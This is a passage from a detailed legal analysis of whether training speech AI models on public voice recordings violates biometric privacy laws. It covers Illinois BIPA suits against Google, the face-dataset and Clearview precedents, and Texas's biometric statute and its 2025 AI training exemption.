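At this stage the plaintiffs don't need proof, only enough facts to make the allegation plausible. Two rulings in other cases help the companies. In September 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed copyright claims over ten of Google's AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, though she let some other claims continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a BIPA suit by Samsung phone and tablet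 users because they had not plausibly alleged that the company has their data, as Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reported. The Samsung decision probably hurts the journalists more, because the Seventh Circuit's decisions bind the courts hearing their cases.

The California judge also dismissed every claim against Alphabet. To avoid the same result, the *Marin* plaintiffs argue over several pages that Sundar Pichai runs both Alphabet and Google, that Alphabet's annual report describes central AI research as one of its own activities, and that Google otherwise acted as Alphabet's agent.

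The plaintiffs answer that they can't identify specific recordings because only Google knows what it trained on and it has refused to say. They have a point, because if they had to identify one before discovery, a developer could defeat such suits by keeping its sources secret. But secrecy alone can't make it plausible that a particular recording was used, or anyone with a recording online could sue any company that trains speech models.

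The inference that a speaker's voice was used in training is much stronger for some speakers than for others. If a developer chose one in every 1,000 public recordings at random, a broadcaster with 1,000 programs online would have a 63% chance of being in the training set, while a guest who gave a single interview would have a 0.1% chance. Developers don't choose at random, and the share Google used could be far larger or smaller. Still, Marin and Lacour can make a more plausible claim than most of the people they want to represent. The inference is also probably stronger against Google, which runs YouTube, than against a company with no such library.

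### Whether training isolates a speaker

Google argues that even if a recording was in the training data, nobody measured the speaker's voice separately. In *Kogon*, it told the court that the musicians had not identified any stage at which it extracted or stored one person's vocal features. By the musicians' own account, Google removed the artists' names, cut the songs into short clips and turned the clips into tokens. Lyria can produce a baritone on request, but Google says the musicians themselves allege that the model learned to do this by matching sounds with written descriptions, which requires no voiceprint.

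Google relies partly on *Martell v. X*, which Judge Harjani himself decided in 2024. The social network X used software called PhotoDNA to compute a code, called a hash, from each photo users uploaded. The plaintiff argued that computing the hash must have involved scanning the faces in the photo. As Google describes the ruling, Harjani dismissed the claim because a hash can be unique to a photo without measuring anyone's face. Google also cites *Hooks v. CloudSpotter*, in which a judge of the same court dismissed a BIPA claim in April 2026 because the plaintiff had not explained how the company's software "actually operates" in a way that collects biometric information.

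The comparison with *Martell* is limited because X's hash only had to be a code for a photo, whereas codec tokens must preserve enough of a sound to rebuild it, including the voice. Zhou and colleagues could often identify speakers from the tokens.

The argument is also weaker for speech than for music. Google can reasonably compare tokens from a pop song to a hash of a whole photo because they describe the singer, drums and guitar together, but tokens from a studio audiobook describe little besides one voice. Even if Judge Harjani accepts the comparison in *Kogon*, Judge Perry could still reject it for Dorcus's audiobooks.

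The *Marin* plaintiffs have tried to avoid the fault that the judge found in *Hooks*. They use Google's own research to describe SoundStream and AudioLM in some detail, but they can't yet show that Google's commercial models work the same way. Their strongest example is the voice cloning key, which Google makes from a clip that someone supplies to a finished product. The key shows what a trained model can do with a new sample, but it isn't evidence that Google made a key for anyone in the training data.

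The musicians found a more direct statement in the privacy notice for ProducerAI, a Google music service, where Google warns users that the models "may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google replies that the notice covers only recordings that people upload to ProducerAI, which is a fair reading. But if Google thinks a music model may extract a voiceprint from an uploaded song, its lawyers will have to explain why a similar model would not do so with a song in the training data. They may argue that Google included the warning only as a precaution.

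Google also argues that anyone can inspect Magenta RealTime's parameters, yet the musicians have not found a single voiceprint there. This is a reasonable criticism of plaintiffs who claim to know what a closed model contains. It would be stronger if Google could show that somebody had searched the parameters with a method capable of finding a voiceprint. Google's argument also relies on the same public release that the journalists cite as a failure to protect voiceprints.

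If Google did isolate speakers, it may have done so before training, because developers often use diarization software to prepare their data. Evidence from discovery that Google had computed speaker embeddings from the plaintiffs' podcasts would help the plaintiffs more than any argument about tokens.

### Whether the data could identify anyone

Google also relies on the rule from *Zellmer* that data must be able to identify a person. It argues that even if it had measured the musicians' voices, they have not alleged that it could identify them from those measurements. It quotes an earlier ruling, in a case against Samsung, that the data must reveal "an individual's identity, not simply an individual's feature". On that view, a system that can tell a soprano from a baritone has recognized only a feature of the voice.

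The journalists answer that Google obtained their names with the recordings, because podcast platforms and broadcast archives label each program. If so, Google had voice samples that it knew belonged to particular people, which McDonald's said it did not have in the drive-through case.

This answer is convincing for the moment when Google allegedly downloaded a file, but less so for what came later. The *Kogon* musicians allege that Google stripped out the artists' names in the first step of training, and Google now cites that allegation in its own defense. The defense is good if a judge considers only the tokens, but if the judge also considers Google's other records, a log of each file's web address could be enough to restore the artist's name. Similar links helped Natalie Delgado's case against Meta survive summary judgment.

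The journalists propose to find class members by using Google's logs and running speaker-identification software on the training audio. If this worked, it would also be evidence that Google could have identified the speakers. The software alone would not be reliable enough, because searching so much audio for one narrator could return thousands of false matches. The search would also measure the voice of everyone else in the collection, most of whom never agreed to it. Logs would be a better way to find class members, if Google kept them.

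### YouTube's terms of service

Google's lead argument in *Kogon* is that the musicians gave it permission. Anyone who uploads to YouTube gives the service and Alphabet's other companies broad permission to use, copy and adapt the content worldwide without payment. Google says its terms have contained essentially the same grant since at least 2008.

Loevy & Loevy argue that Google's older terms did not cover training. They say that in September 2024 Google added an express right to use uploads for "machine learning and AI applications", which it would not have needed if the older terms had already allowed this. Companies often add wording just to remove doubt, so the change is only modest evidence about what the old terms meant.

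The scope of the license hardly matters for the BIPA claims. Google concedes in a footnote that the license does not cover the musicians' BIPA claim, because the act requires a separate and specific written release. Meta's terms defeated Nicholas Robinson's anti-hacking suit, but a separate BIPA case against the company continues (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

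The license is even less useful against the journalists. Many people in their proposed class never uploaded anything to YouTube. They speak in interviews, news clips and podcasts that other people posted, and the plaintiffs argue that an uploader can't give Google rights that belong to the speaker. Section 15(b) supports that argument, just as it prevents a meeting host from signing for a guest. YouTube's terms also don't apply to recordings that Google may have copied from other websites.

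YouTube lets creators decide whether outside companies may train AI on their videos. According to the plaintiffs, that setting does not restrict Google. A guest on someone else's channel can't use the setting.

### Whether copyright law overrides BIPA

Google has conceded that the license does not cover the BIPA claim, but it still uses the license to argue that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, the claim. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim if the claim concerns a work that copyright covers, such as a song, and the state law protects a right equivalent to one that copyright gives, such as the right to copy, adapt or perform the work. A claim survives if it requires an additional element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

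Google argues that the musicians are really objecting to how it used their recordings. They licensed those recordings to YouTube, and in Google's view BIPA would let them take the license back. Google cites *Baltimore Orioles v. Major League Baseball Players Association*, in which the Seventh Circuit held in 1986 that baseball players could not use their publicity rights against broadcasts of their games. In *Laws v. Sony* (2006), the Ninth Circuit likewise rejected a singer's publicity claim because she was essentially objecting to how Sony had used her recording.

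The *Marin* complaint does not address preemption directly, but the plaintiffs' description of BIPA's protection as "personal to the speaker" suggests an answer. BIPA's consent rule applies to measuring a voice, whether or not anyone copies a recording. A company could violate it by analyzing a live phone call. A record label that owned every right in a song would still need the singer's release before making a voiceprint from it. By contrast, the players and the singer in Google's cases objected to the use of the performance itself, which is much closer to what copyright controls.

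Preemption also adds little to Google's argument that training does not isolate anyone's voice. If Google only copied recordings, the BIPA claim fails even without preemption, because there is no voiceprint. If Google did extract voiceprints, it did more than copy, which weakens the preemption defense. Preemption therefore threatens the publicity claims more, since they resemble the ones that failed in *Baltimore Orioles* and *Laws*.

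Copyright preemption could still matter in a BIPA case when the copyright owner has approved the training. Suppose an audiobook publisher licenses its catalog to a speech developer, and the training does create voiceprints of the narrators. A BIPA suit by the narrators would interfere with the publisher's licensing of recordings it owns. Google quotes a federal appeals court that rejected a state claim because it would "impair the ability of a copyright holder or licensee to exploit" their rights. For new books, the publisher could avoid the conflict by including a BIPA release in narrators' contracts. For older books, it would have to find each narrator and ask for a release, and some would refuse or want to be paid.

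## Where training happens and whether data is public: lessons from face datasets

The journalists suing Google recorded their work in Illinois, but Google may have trained its voice models in another state, on audio that anyone could play online. Companies sued under BIPA over photographs of faces have already tried defenses based on similar facts. They have had some success arguing that an Illinois statute does not apply to work done elsewhere, but much less arguing that the photos were public or that analyzing them is protected speech.

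### The Illinois territorial test

Illinois courts presume that a state statute applies only inside Illinois unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, and BIPA contains no such provision. The Illinois Supreme Court explained how to treat events spread over several states in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), in which car owners around the country sued the insurer under an Illinois consumer-fraud statute. The court held that the statute covered a transaction only if the relevant circumstances occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The owners from other states lost, even though State Farm has its headquarters in Illinois. The court gave no formula for applying this test, so judges weigh the facts of each case.

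Location is easy to establish for a fingerprint scanner in a Chicago warehouse, but harder for data that a company takes from the internet, because the person, the website and the company's computers may all be in different states. In *Rivera v. Google*, the 2017 case about face templates, the judge wanted evidence before deciding this question, according to National Law Review's *Biometric Data Claims against Google Survive*.

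The territorial test is separate from personal jurisdiction, which is a court's power over a company from another state. Google might have to defend itself in Chicago and still win because BIPA does not cover what it did.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset

Researchers at IBM made the Diversity in Faces dataset from a collection of 100 million Flickr photos. They measured facial features in some of the photos, hoping to help developers build face recognition that worked better for women and people with darker skin. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents who had uploaded photos to Flickr, sued IBM and several other companies that had obtained the dataset. Neither had dealt directly with any of the companies.

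IBM had made the measurements itself. In 2020 Judge Charles Kocoras in Chicago called its territorial defense premature, along with its argument that the US Constitution stops Illinois from regulating commerce in other states, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The parties agreed to end the case in May 2023, so the court never decided whether IBM's work had a close enough connection to Illinois.

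Microsoft and Amazon had obtained a finished dataset. Two people associated with Microsoft downloaded it, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Washington Federal Court Awards Important BIPA Win*. Biometric Update's *Microsoft, Amazon granted summary judgement in biometric data privacy lawsuits* places the relevant activity in data centers in Washington and New York. Judge James Robart in Seattle let the plaintiffs gather evidence, then granted summary judgment to both companies in October 2022.

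Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* sets out Robart's reasons. Other organizations had collected the photos and produced the face scans, and there was no evidence that anyone at Amazon had downloaded, reviewed or evaluated the dataset in Illinois. Robart added that Microsoft would have won even if its systems had split up the dataset, encrypted it and stored it on an Illinois server, so in his view a server in the state is not enough by itself to bring a company under BIPA.

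Robart also found that neither company had used the dataset to train or improve its face recognition, which defeated a separate claim for unjust enrichment. A developer that built a commercial speech model from people's recordings could not make that argument, but the territorial ruling did not depend on this finding.

Google allegedly asked IBM for permission and downloaded the dataset from a link that IBM supplied. *Google Defeats BIPA Suit Over IBM Face Dataset, For Now* (Kim, 2024) reported that Judge Beth Labson Freeman in San Jose dismissed the case in March 2024 but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their complaint. Google (2024) quoted her reasoning in a later brief. The plaintiffs had argued that Google failed to notify them in Illinois, but Freeman answered that without a "direct interaction" between them and Google, they had not shown that it owed them any notice.

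This reasoning is hard to reconcile with section 15(b), which applies to a company that buys an identifier or "otherwise obtain[s]" it. A company can do either without dealing with the person. If BIPA always required direct interaction, it would protect almost nobody whose data a developer had copied from the web.

The plaintiffs then added that Google has offices in Chicago, that its engineers there work on Pixel phones, and that Google wanted the dataset so it could make face recognition on those phones fairer. Google replied that having a Chicago office does not show where it obtained the data. At a hearing in October 2024, Freeman told the plaintiffs' lawyer, "I think you have crossed the line into having a claim". She also warned that the case would be over if it turned out that "nothing important with the dataset happened in Illinois", according to Courthouse News' *After setbacks,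 Google privacy suit moves forward*.

On December 5, 2024, she let a reduced version of the suit continue (Konnath, *Google Must Face Trimmed BIPA Suit Over IBM Dataset*, 2024). The parties announced a settlement on October 10, 2025, without disclosing the terms (MLex, *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set*, 2025). The court therefore never found out what, if anything, Google had done with the dataset in Chicago.

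### Callers and app users in Illinois

Courts have since applied the territorial test to voices in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*, the case about calls to the financial company John Hancock. The callers first sued in southern Illinois, where the judge threw out the case because nothing had happened in the state except their own phone use, according to the news site Cities 92.9. They sued again in Delaware, where Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Amazon in October 2024 because the callers had not shown that its conduct took place primarily and substantially in Illinois, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Web Services Prevails in Illinois Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2024).

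The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the result on May 12, 2026. Finnegan's *New Appellate Opinion in Amazon Biometric Data Case May Signal 'Narrowing' Scope* (2026) reports that the territorial limit and BIPA's exemption for financial institutions together barred the claims. The exemption protected Pindrop, the firm that allegedly made the voiceprints.

Location has been less of an obstacle when people in Illinois used the defendant's own product. In the Alexa Voice ID case, Amazon argued that the evidence did not show which users were in Illinois when they enrolled. The judge was satisfied that Amazon's records could settle this, according to Duane Morris. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld class status in a suit over Amazon's virtual try-on feature for lipstick and glasses. It agreed that the shoppers' shared questions outweighed individual questions about location,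 as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Shed Class Status in Virtual Try-On Privacy Suit* (2025) reported.

A case about training has no enrollment records of this kind. A podcast may be labeled as produced in Chicago even though one guest spoke by phone from Indiana.

### Applying the test to the journalists' recordings

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether BIPA applies to a speech model that a company trained outside Illinois on public recordings, so any answer must be inferred from the face and call-center cases. The table compares the facts in the Diversity in Faces cases with the allegations in *Marin*, the journalists' suit against Google.

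| Circumstance | Diversity in Faces cases | Allegations in *Marin* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the people were | Illinois residents uploaded photos there | The plaintiffs recorded their voices in Illinois |
| How the company got the data | It downloaded a finished dataset from IBM | Google copied recordings from its own and other platforms |
| Who measured the people | IBM | Google |
| Where the company used the data | No evidence of use in Illinois by Microsoft or Amazon | Google trained largely in US data centers, with no state named |
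| Connection with products | Microsoft and Amazon did not use the data to improve face recognition | Google sells the resulting voice products in Illinois |

The place of training is the most useful fact for Google. The plaintiffs name research offices in Mountain View, New York and Princeton, but do not allege that Google trained its models in Illinois. They allege that about 1,800 people work at its Chicago offices, some of them on cloud infrastructure for its AI products. That helps establish personal jurisdiction, but it would help with the territorial test only if those employees worked on collecting or analyzing the recordings.

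The plaintiffs rely heavily on where the recordings were made. Loevy & Loevy argue that the biometric data is "of Illinois origin" wherever Google processed it, because the speakers were in the state when they spoke. But the callers in *McGoveran* also spoke from Illinois, and they lost. The journalists' position is better in that they also made and published finished recordings in Illinois, but worse in that a broadcast may pass through several websites before a developer copies it, while a caller's voice reaches the company's system directly.

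The plaintiffs seem to anticipate a comparison with the IBM dataset. They insist that Google's conduct was "not the passive receipt of an anonymized dataset assembled by a third party", because their recordings carried their names and often named Chicago. This distinguishes Google from Microsoft, which received measurements that IBM had already made, but it is less convincing as evidence that Google targeted Illinois. The plaintiffs say that someone who knew the Illinois media would have recognized where their work came from, but software collecting audio in bulk probably did not check for this.

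Their evidence about Google's own services is more helpful because it shows that Google had copies of some recordings without needing another company's dataset. Google Podcasts distributed series by Alison Flowers and Robin Amer until it closed in 2024, and Google Play Books offers Lindsey Dorcus's audiobooks. If Google trained on these recordings, the claims would still require relevant conduct by Google in Illinois.

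Sales in Illinois matter more to claims under BIPA's profit rule than to claims under its consent rule. In the face case, Google itself argued that a profit claim depends on where the company sold the data or otherwise profited from it. The journalists can point to Illinois customers who pay for Google's synthetic voices. The consent rule concerns how a company obtained a voiceprint, so sales made years later are weaker evidence of where a violation occurred.

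A developer that downloads or buys speech data is in a position closer to Microsoft's. If the data includes speaker embeddings, the supplier has already measured the voices, and the developer can argue that it only received the results outside Illinois. If the data contains only audio, the developer makes any measurements itself but can still argue that it made them outside Illinois.

Each side can argue that the other's rule leads to an awkward result. If the location of the computers decides whether BIPA applies, a developer can avoid the law by training in Iowa, even on thousands of hours of Chicago radio. If having speakers in Illinois is enough, the state's consent rule will in practice govern almost every large speech dataset in the country, since nearly all will include somebody from Illinois. A judge could avoid both results by considering where the company obtained the recordings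 and whether it dealt with Illinois speakers, publishers or customers to get them.

Judge Perry may not have to decide the territorial question soon. Kaamel lists the main arguments in Google's motion to dismiss *Marin*, and none concerns location. Google could still raise the territorial defense at summary judgment, the stage at which Microsoft and Amazon won.

### Public photos and the Clearview cases

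BIPA has no exception for information that is already public, and posting something online is not a written release. IBM argued that its dataset came from photographs, which BIPA excludes from its definition of a biometric identifier. Judge Kocoras rejected the idea that this exclusion also covers measurements a company makes from a photo. A published podcast is unlikely to give a developer more protection than a published photo, especially as BIPA does not list sound recordings among its exclusions. Texas has an explicit rule that public media alone generally does not show consent.

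Clearview AI, a New York company, has tested the public-data defense most fully. It copied billions of photos from websites and computed a list of numbers from each face so that customers such as police forces could upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it in an Illinois state court, and other people brought class actions that ended up before a federal judge in Chicago.

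Clearview argued that the First Amendment protects gathering and analyzing public information. In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson accepted that this activity had some constitutional protection but refused to dismiss the case. She applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law not aimed at any particular message can survive if it serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. She found that BIPA met this test because it protects people's privacy and security while allowing companies to make faceprints with consent. Clearview objected that it could not get consent from so many strangers, but Meyerson considered this a problem of the company's own making, since it had built its database without first checking that it was lawful.

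Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman applied the same standard in the federal class action, *In re Clearview AI* (2022), and reached the same conclusion. Both judges also rejected Clearview's territorial defense at that stage, even though Clearview had taken the photos from websites without dealing with the people in them. The journalists can cite those rulings against Freeman's demand for direct interaction. Google can answer that Clearview's customers in Illinois were searching for people's faces, whereas Google's customers there are buying synthetic speech.

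The same difference affects the profit claim. As Google noted in its brief, Coleman let that claim continue because Clearview's customers paid to search a database containing the plaintiffs' biometric information. Someone who buys narration generated by a speech model cannot search the voices in its training data.

Both cases settled, so neither produced an appellate ruling on the First Amendment. In its May 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop offering its face database to most private companies and individuals nationwide. It also agreed not to sell access to Illinois agencies, including the police, for five years. It had to let Illinois residents request that their faces be blocked from search results, and to spend $50,000 advertising that option. It could keep its database and continue selling access to federal agencies and police in other states.

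The class settlement, which Coleman approved in March 2025, gave people across the country a claim to 23% of Clearview's value because the company could not afford a large cash payment. At a valuation of $225 million, that share was worth about $51.75 million. The class would get money if, for example, Clearview went public or was sold. The class's representative could instead choose a share of Clearview's revenue. A group of state attorneys general objected that the deal did not restrict Clearview's conduct and gave the company's victims a stake in its success.

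### Whether training a speech model is protected speech

Speech developers have a somewhat better First Amendment argument than Clearview had, because their models produce narration, translations and conversation, which are more obviously expressive than a list of matching faces. The privacy interest may also be weaker if a model cannot reveal who was speaking. A developer could then argue that requiring written consent from everyone in millions of hours of audio restricts far more speech than is necessary to protect privacy.

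The plaintiffs would reply that BIPA requires consent before a company takes a voiceprint and does not restrict what a model may output. A developer that trains without taking voiceprints does not violate it. On this view, the constitutional defense matters only after the plaintiffs have proved that the developer took voiceprints, and a developer that took them looks more like Clearview. This is probably the better argument under intermediate scrutiny, but it is weaker if judges define "voiceprint" so broadly that nobody can train a speech model without taking one.

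The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery and two others filed a class action in Boston against the song generator Suno over the use of artists' names and voices, including a BIPA claim. Suno recently raised a First Amendment defense, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). Even if that is right, the argument concerns names in prompts and does little to answer a claim about measuring voices.

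On November 25, 2026, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss, but only because the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint the day before (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). Suno can raise the defense again in response to the new complaint.

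## Texas and other US states

In 2025, Texas legislators exempted most training of speech models from the state's biometric statute, while Illinois has left the issue to its courts. The Texas statute still covers many systems that recognize people, and the state has used it to win two very large settlements, one of which partly concerned voices.

### What the Texas statute requires

Lawyers usually call section 503.001 the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act, or CUBI. Like BIPA, it lists voiceprints without defining them. It does not define "capture" or "commercial purpose" either, so Texas courts could face many of the same disputes as Illinois courts.

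A company must give notice and get consent before it captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but unlike in Illinois, a recorded message and a spoken "yes" on the phone could be enough.

Texas law is stricter than BIPA about disclosing voiceprints. BIPA lets a company disclose a voiceprint if the speaker consents. Texas lets a company sell, lease or disclose one only under certain conditions: the speaker has agreed to disclosure for identification if they disappear or die, the disclosure completes a financial transaction the speaker authorized, it complies with a police warrant, or certain other statutes require or permit it. Read literally, these rules would bar a studio from selling a voice actor's voiceprint to a speech developer even with her consent. The studio could still sell the recordings if a recording alone is not a voiceprint.

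Under the Texas statute, a company must protect voiceprints with reasonable care, and at least as well as its other confidential information. It must destroy them within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after its purpose for collecting them expires. A developer that keeps training new models could argue that its purpose has not expired. Unlike BIPA, the statute has no second deadline that runs from the speaker's last contact with the company.

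The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the statute does not specify whether to count violations by person, by recording or by measurement. Even at one violation per person, a company that unlawfully took voiceprints from a million Texans could owe up to $25 billion. None of those people could sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the statute. The state filed its first case in February 2022, nearly 13 years after the law took effect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that this record shows why people need a right to sue (EFF).

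### Meta's settlement and its clause on training

The first case was against Meta and concerned only faces. In 2011 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which helped users put names to people in photos. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, Meta turned the feature on for all Texans without explaining how it worked, and for more than a decade ran face recognition on virtually every face in the photos they uploaded. The state also alleged that Meta disclosed the resulting data to others and failed to destroy it on time.

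On July 30, 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years, without admitting liability (Hudgins, 2024, *Meta Pays $1.4 Billion Over Texas Biometric Law Violations*). That equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, although the state had accused Meta of taking biometric data from millions of people. The court order also forbids Meta to violate CUBI or the state's deceptive-practices law in its handling of biometric data (according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins), though Meta already had to obey both laws.

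The settlement also lets Meta tell the attorney general about a current or planned use of biometric data, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If the attorney general does not object, the state can object later only if circumstances change materially or if Meta's description was materially false or misleading. Before suing over activities that Meta has not disclosed, the state must give written notice and allow 60 days for talks. Hendrix (2024) concluded in *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion* that Meta was unlikely ever to face such a suit again.

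This arrangement covers AI training. MLex's *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor* quotes a clause on Meta's processing of "images, video, audio or other content during training". If Meta has followed the procedure, Texas may not later argue that this processing makes continued use of the model unlawful under its biometric laws. Although the case was about photographs, the settlement gave Meta a way to protect its speech models in Texas 17 months before the legislature's exemption took effect for everyone. In return, Meta has to describe the training accurately to the state. Google has not done this for the journalists suing it in Illinois.

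### Google's settlement and voiceprints

Bracewell (2025), a law firm, describes two lawsuits that Texas filed against Google in 2022. One, under the state's deceptive-practices law, concerned location tracking and Chrome's Incognito mode. The other, under CUBI, alleged that Google had collected voiceprints and face geometry through Google Photos, Google Assistant and Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera. The voice claims presumably concerned Assistant and the display, which respond to spoken commands.

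Google had some success in court before it settled. *Texas Reaches $1.375B Settlement with Google in Data Privacy Suits* (Casady, 2025) reported that a Texas appeals court threw out the location case in January 2025 because Google's ties to the state were too weak. Days later another appeals court let Google question the state under oath in both cases. According to Biometric Update, the state's lawyers had objected that Google was trying to "investigate the investigator". Texas appealed both rulings.

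Texas and Google announced a $1.375 billion settlement on May 9, 2025, and the attorney general announced on October 31 that Google had signed it. The state published a single total for the claims about location, browsing, faces and voices, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google paid over voiceprints. Google admitted no wrongdoing, according to Inquirer's *Texas secures $1.38 billion settlement with Google*. It had to update its privacy disclosures, which it said it had already done or announced (Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases*, 2025). Google also said the settlement required no new product changes (Washington Examiner's *Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims*).

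The Google settlement is a warning to companies that measure their users' voices, but it is weak evidence of how the law applies to training on podcasts or broadcasts. The state's claims concerned consumer products, and the settlement did not resolve whether Google's software had made voiceprints.

### The 2025 amendment

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) amended CUBI, effective January 1, 2026. The act defines an artificial intelligence system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This definition is broad enough to cover nearly all speech software that uses machine learning, including systems that only recognize speakers.

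Under a new clause, a company can't show notice and consent merely by pointing out that an image or "other media" containing someone's biometric identifiers is online. The clause does not protect people who made the media public themselves. A podcast guest is therefore better protected than the host who uploaded the episode, and an audiobook narrator is better protected if the publisher posted the recording. The state could still argue that a host who uploaded an episode in 2012 was never informed that anyone would measure their voice, because the clause does not clearly treat uploading as consent.

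Because the Texas wording says that media can "contain" a biometric identifier, there is also some support for arguing that a recording contains a voiceprint before any software has measured it. The Illinois attorney general's office reached the opposite conclusion about 911 calls. The Texas legislators more likely meant that software could obtain an identifier from the media.

The most important change for speech developers exempts the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers involved in developing, training, evaluating or offering AI models. The consent rule covers capture, which is not on that list. The state could therefore argue that developers still need consent to make a voiceprint, and that the exemption covers only what they do with it afterward.

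Developers probably have the better argument, though that one has some force. Software captures a voiceprint by processing a recording, and an exemption that still required consent for every measurement would be nearly useless. Another new clause, on later uses of training data, applies only the rules on possession and destruction to identifiers that a company captured for training. Leaving out the consent rule would be odd if developers had needed consent all along. The rule on public recordings would still matter for companies like Clearview AI, which copy people's pictures to identify them.

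The training exemption does not apply if someone uses or deploys a system for "uniquely identifying a specific individual". The clause does not specify who must be using the system. Suppose a developer publishes a general speech model and a customer adds speaker recognition to it, as Li and colleagues did with w2v-BERT 2.0. On a literal reading, the customer's decision could end the developer's exemption for everyone in the training data. Holding only the customer responsible would be more sensible, since the developer did not choose that purpose.

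A separate exemption covers AI systems that companies develop or deploy to prevent or detect fraud, identity theft, harassment and other illegal activity, or to protect the security of a system. It applies even when the AI system identifies people. A Texas retailer that recognized callers' voices only to stop fraud could probably rely on this exemption, but it would not cover using the results for marketing.

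The last change applies when a company captures identifiers for training and later puts them to another commercial use that no exemption covers. For example, a developer might compute speaker embeddings to sort podcasts by speaker, then use them to recognize podcasters who phone its sales line. If the embeddings are voiceprints, the developer would have to protect them, follow limits on selling them and destroy them on time, or face penalties. The clause does not mention consent. The state could argue that the ordinary consent rule applies again once the developer starts identifying people, but that rule requires consent before capture, and the capture happened earlier.

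### A second set of penalties

The 2025 act also created a new chapter of AI rules and made every violation of CUBI a violation of that chapter too. Under the new chapter, the attorney general must notify a company in writing and give it 60 days to correct the problem. If the company does not, a court can impose these penalties:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One that the court considers curable | $10,000 to $12,000 |
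| One that the court considers incurable | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| One that continues | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

A company that takes a voiceprint without consent may be unable to cure the violation, because it can delete the voiceprint but can't obtain consent retroactively.

It is unclear whether a company gets the 60 days if the state seeks only CUBI's older penalty of up to $25,000. The new chapter forbids the attorney general to "bring an action" during that period and does not limit the ban to actions under the chapter. That wording favors companies. But CUBI itself authorizes suits without a waiting period, and the legislature did not change the sentence authorizing them when it amended the rest of the section.

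The new chapter could also help the state find out what data a developer used for training. After receiving a complaint through its website, the attorney general's office can demand a description of the type of data used to train a system. The journalists suing Google in Illinois cannot demand this information before discovery.

The chapter's definition of "biometric data" excludes audio recordings and data generated from them, but it applies only to a section that mainly restricts how government bodies use AI to identify people. CUBI has its own definition, and the legislature did not add the exclusion there.

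### Three models under Texas law

Under the amended statute, a company that trains a transcription model on podcasts probably has no obligations to the speakers. CUBI does not apply to the model's spectral features and hidden-layer outputs unless they are voiceprints, and if they are, the training exemption should cover them, along with any speaker embeddings the company computed to prepare its data. The exemption also extends to "otherwise offering" a model, so it arguably covers processing customers' speech once the product is on sale.

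A meeting assistant that labels someone "Speaker 1" probably does not identify a specific individual. If it recognizes a participant's voice from last week and puts her name on the transcript, it does identify her, and the company would need her consent.

A company that builds a speaker-recognition model can train and evaluate it under the exemption, but the exemption may no longer apply once a customer starts using the model. A hotel chain that used the model to greet callers by name would have to inform them and get their consent. A bank could rely on the older exemption for voiceprint data that financial institutions retain, and a company fighting fraud could rely on the security exemption.

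It is harder to say whether the hotel's use ends the exemption for the people whose recordings the developer used for training. The hotel is not trying to identify them, but the statute refers to identifying "a specific individual", who need not be someone in the training data. On a literal reading, the exemption would therefore end for all of them. That reading is more plausible here than for a general speech model, because the developer built and sold this system to identify people.

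The training exemption seems to protect voice-cloning tools more than speaker-recognition tools. The profile that a cloning tool makes may well be a voiceprint, but the tool uses it to imitate the speaker and works just as well if nobody knows who the speaker is. The exemption therefore probably covers the profile as well as the model. The state could argue that copying one person's voice requires singling it out from all others, though that stretches the phrase "uniquely identifying".

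Before they allow cloning, some providers compare a voice sample with a recording of the speaker giving consent. That check identifies someone, but a provider could defend it as a way to prevent fraud. The result is a little strange, since someone whose voice is cloned without permission may have more reason to complain than a caller whom a hotel recognizes. Other laws, including those on digital replicas, may protect cloned speakers better than CUBI does.

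### Washington, Colorado and California

About 20 states have general consumer privacy laws that treat biometric data as sensitive. Many of these laws don't count audio recordings, or data generated from them, as biometric data, so their biometric rules place few limits on speech developers. Texas has had such a law alongside CUBI since July 2024, and the attorney general enforces both, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Texas AG's Settlement of Facial Recognition Suit Is One More Signal* (2024).

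Laws in Washington, Colorado and California differ more in substance.

| Law | Voice data covered | Main rule | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's biometric statute (2017) | Voiceprints, but not data generated from audio recordings | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use | Attorney general |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Identifying data, including voice recordings from which software can extract a template | Consent, unless the company needs the data for something the person requested | Attorney general and individuals |
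| Colorado's biometric amendment (2024) | Voiceprints and other measurements that can be processed to identify someone | Notice and consent before collection | Attorney general and district attorneys |
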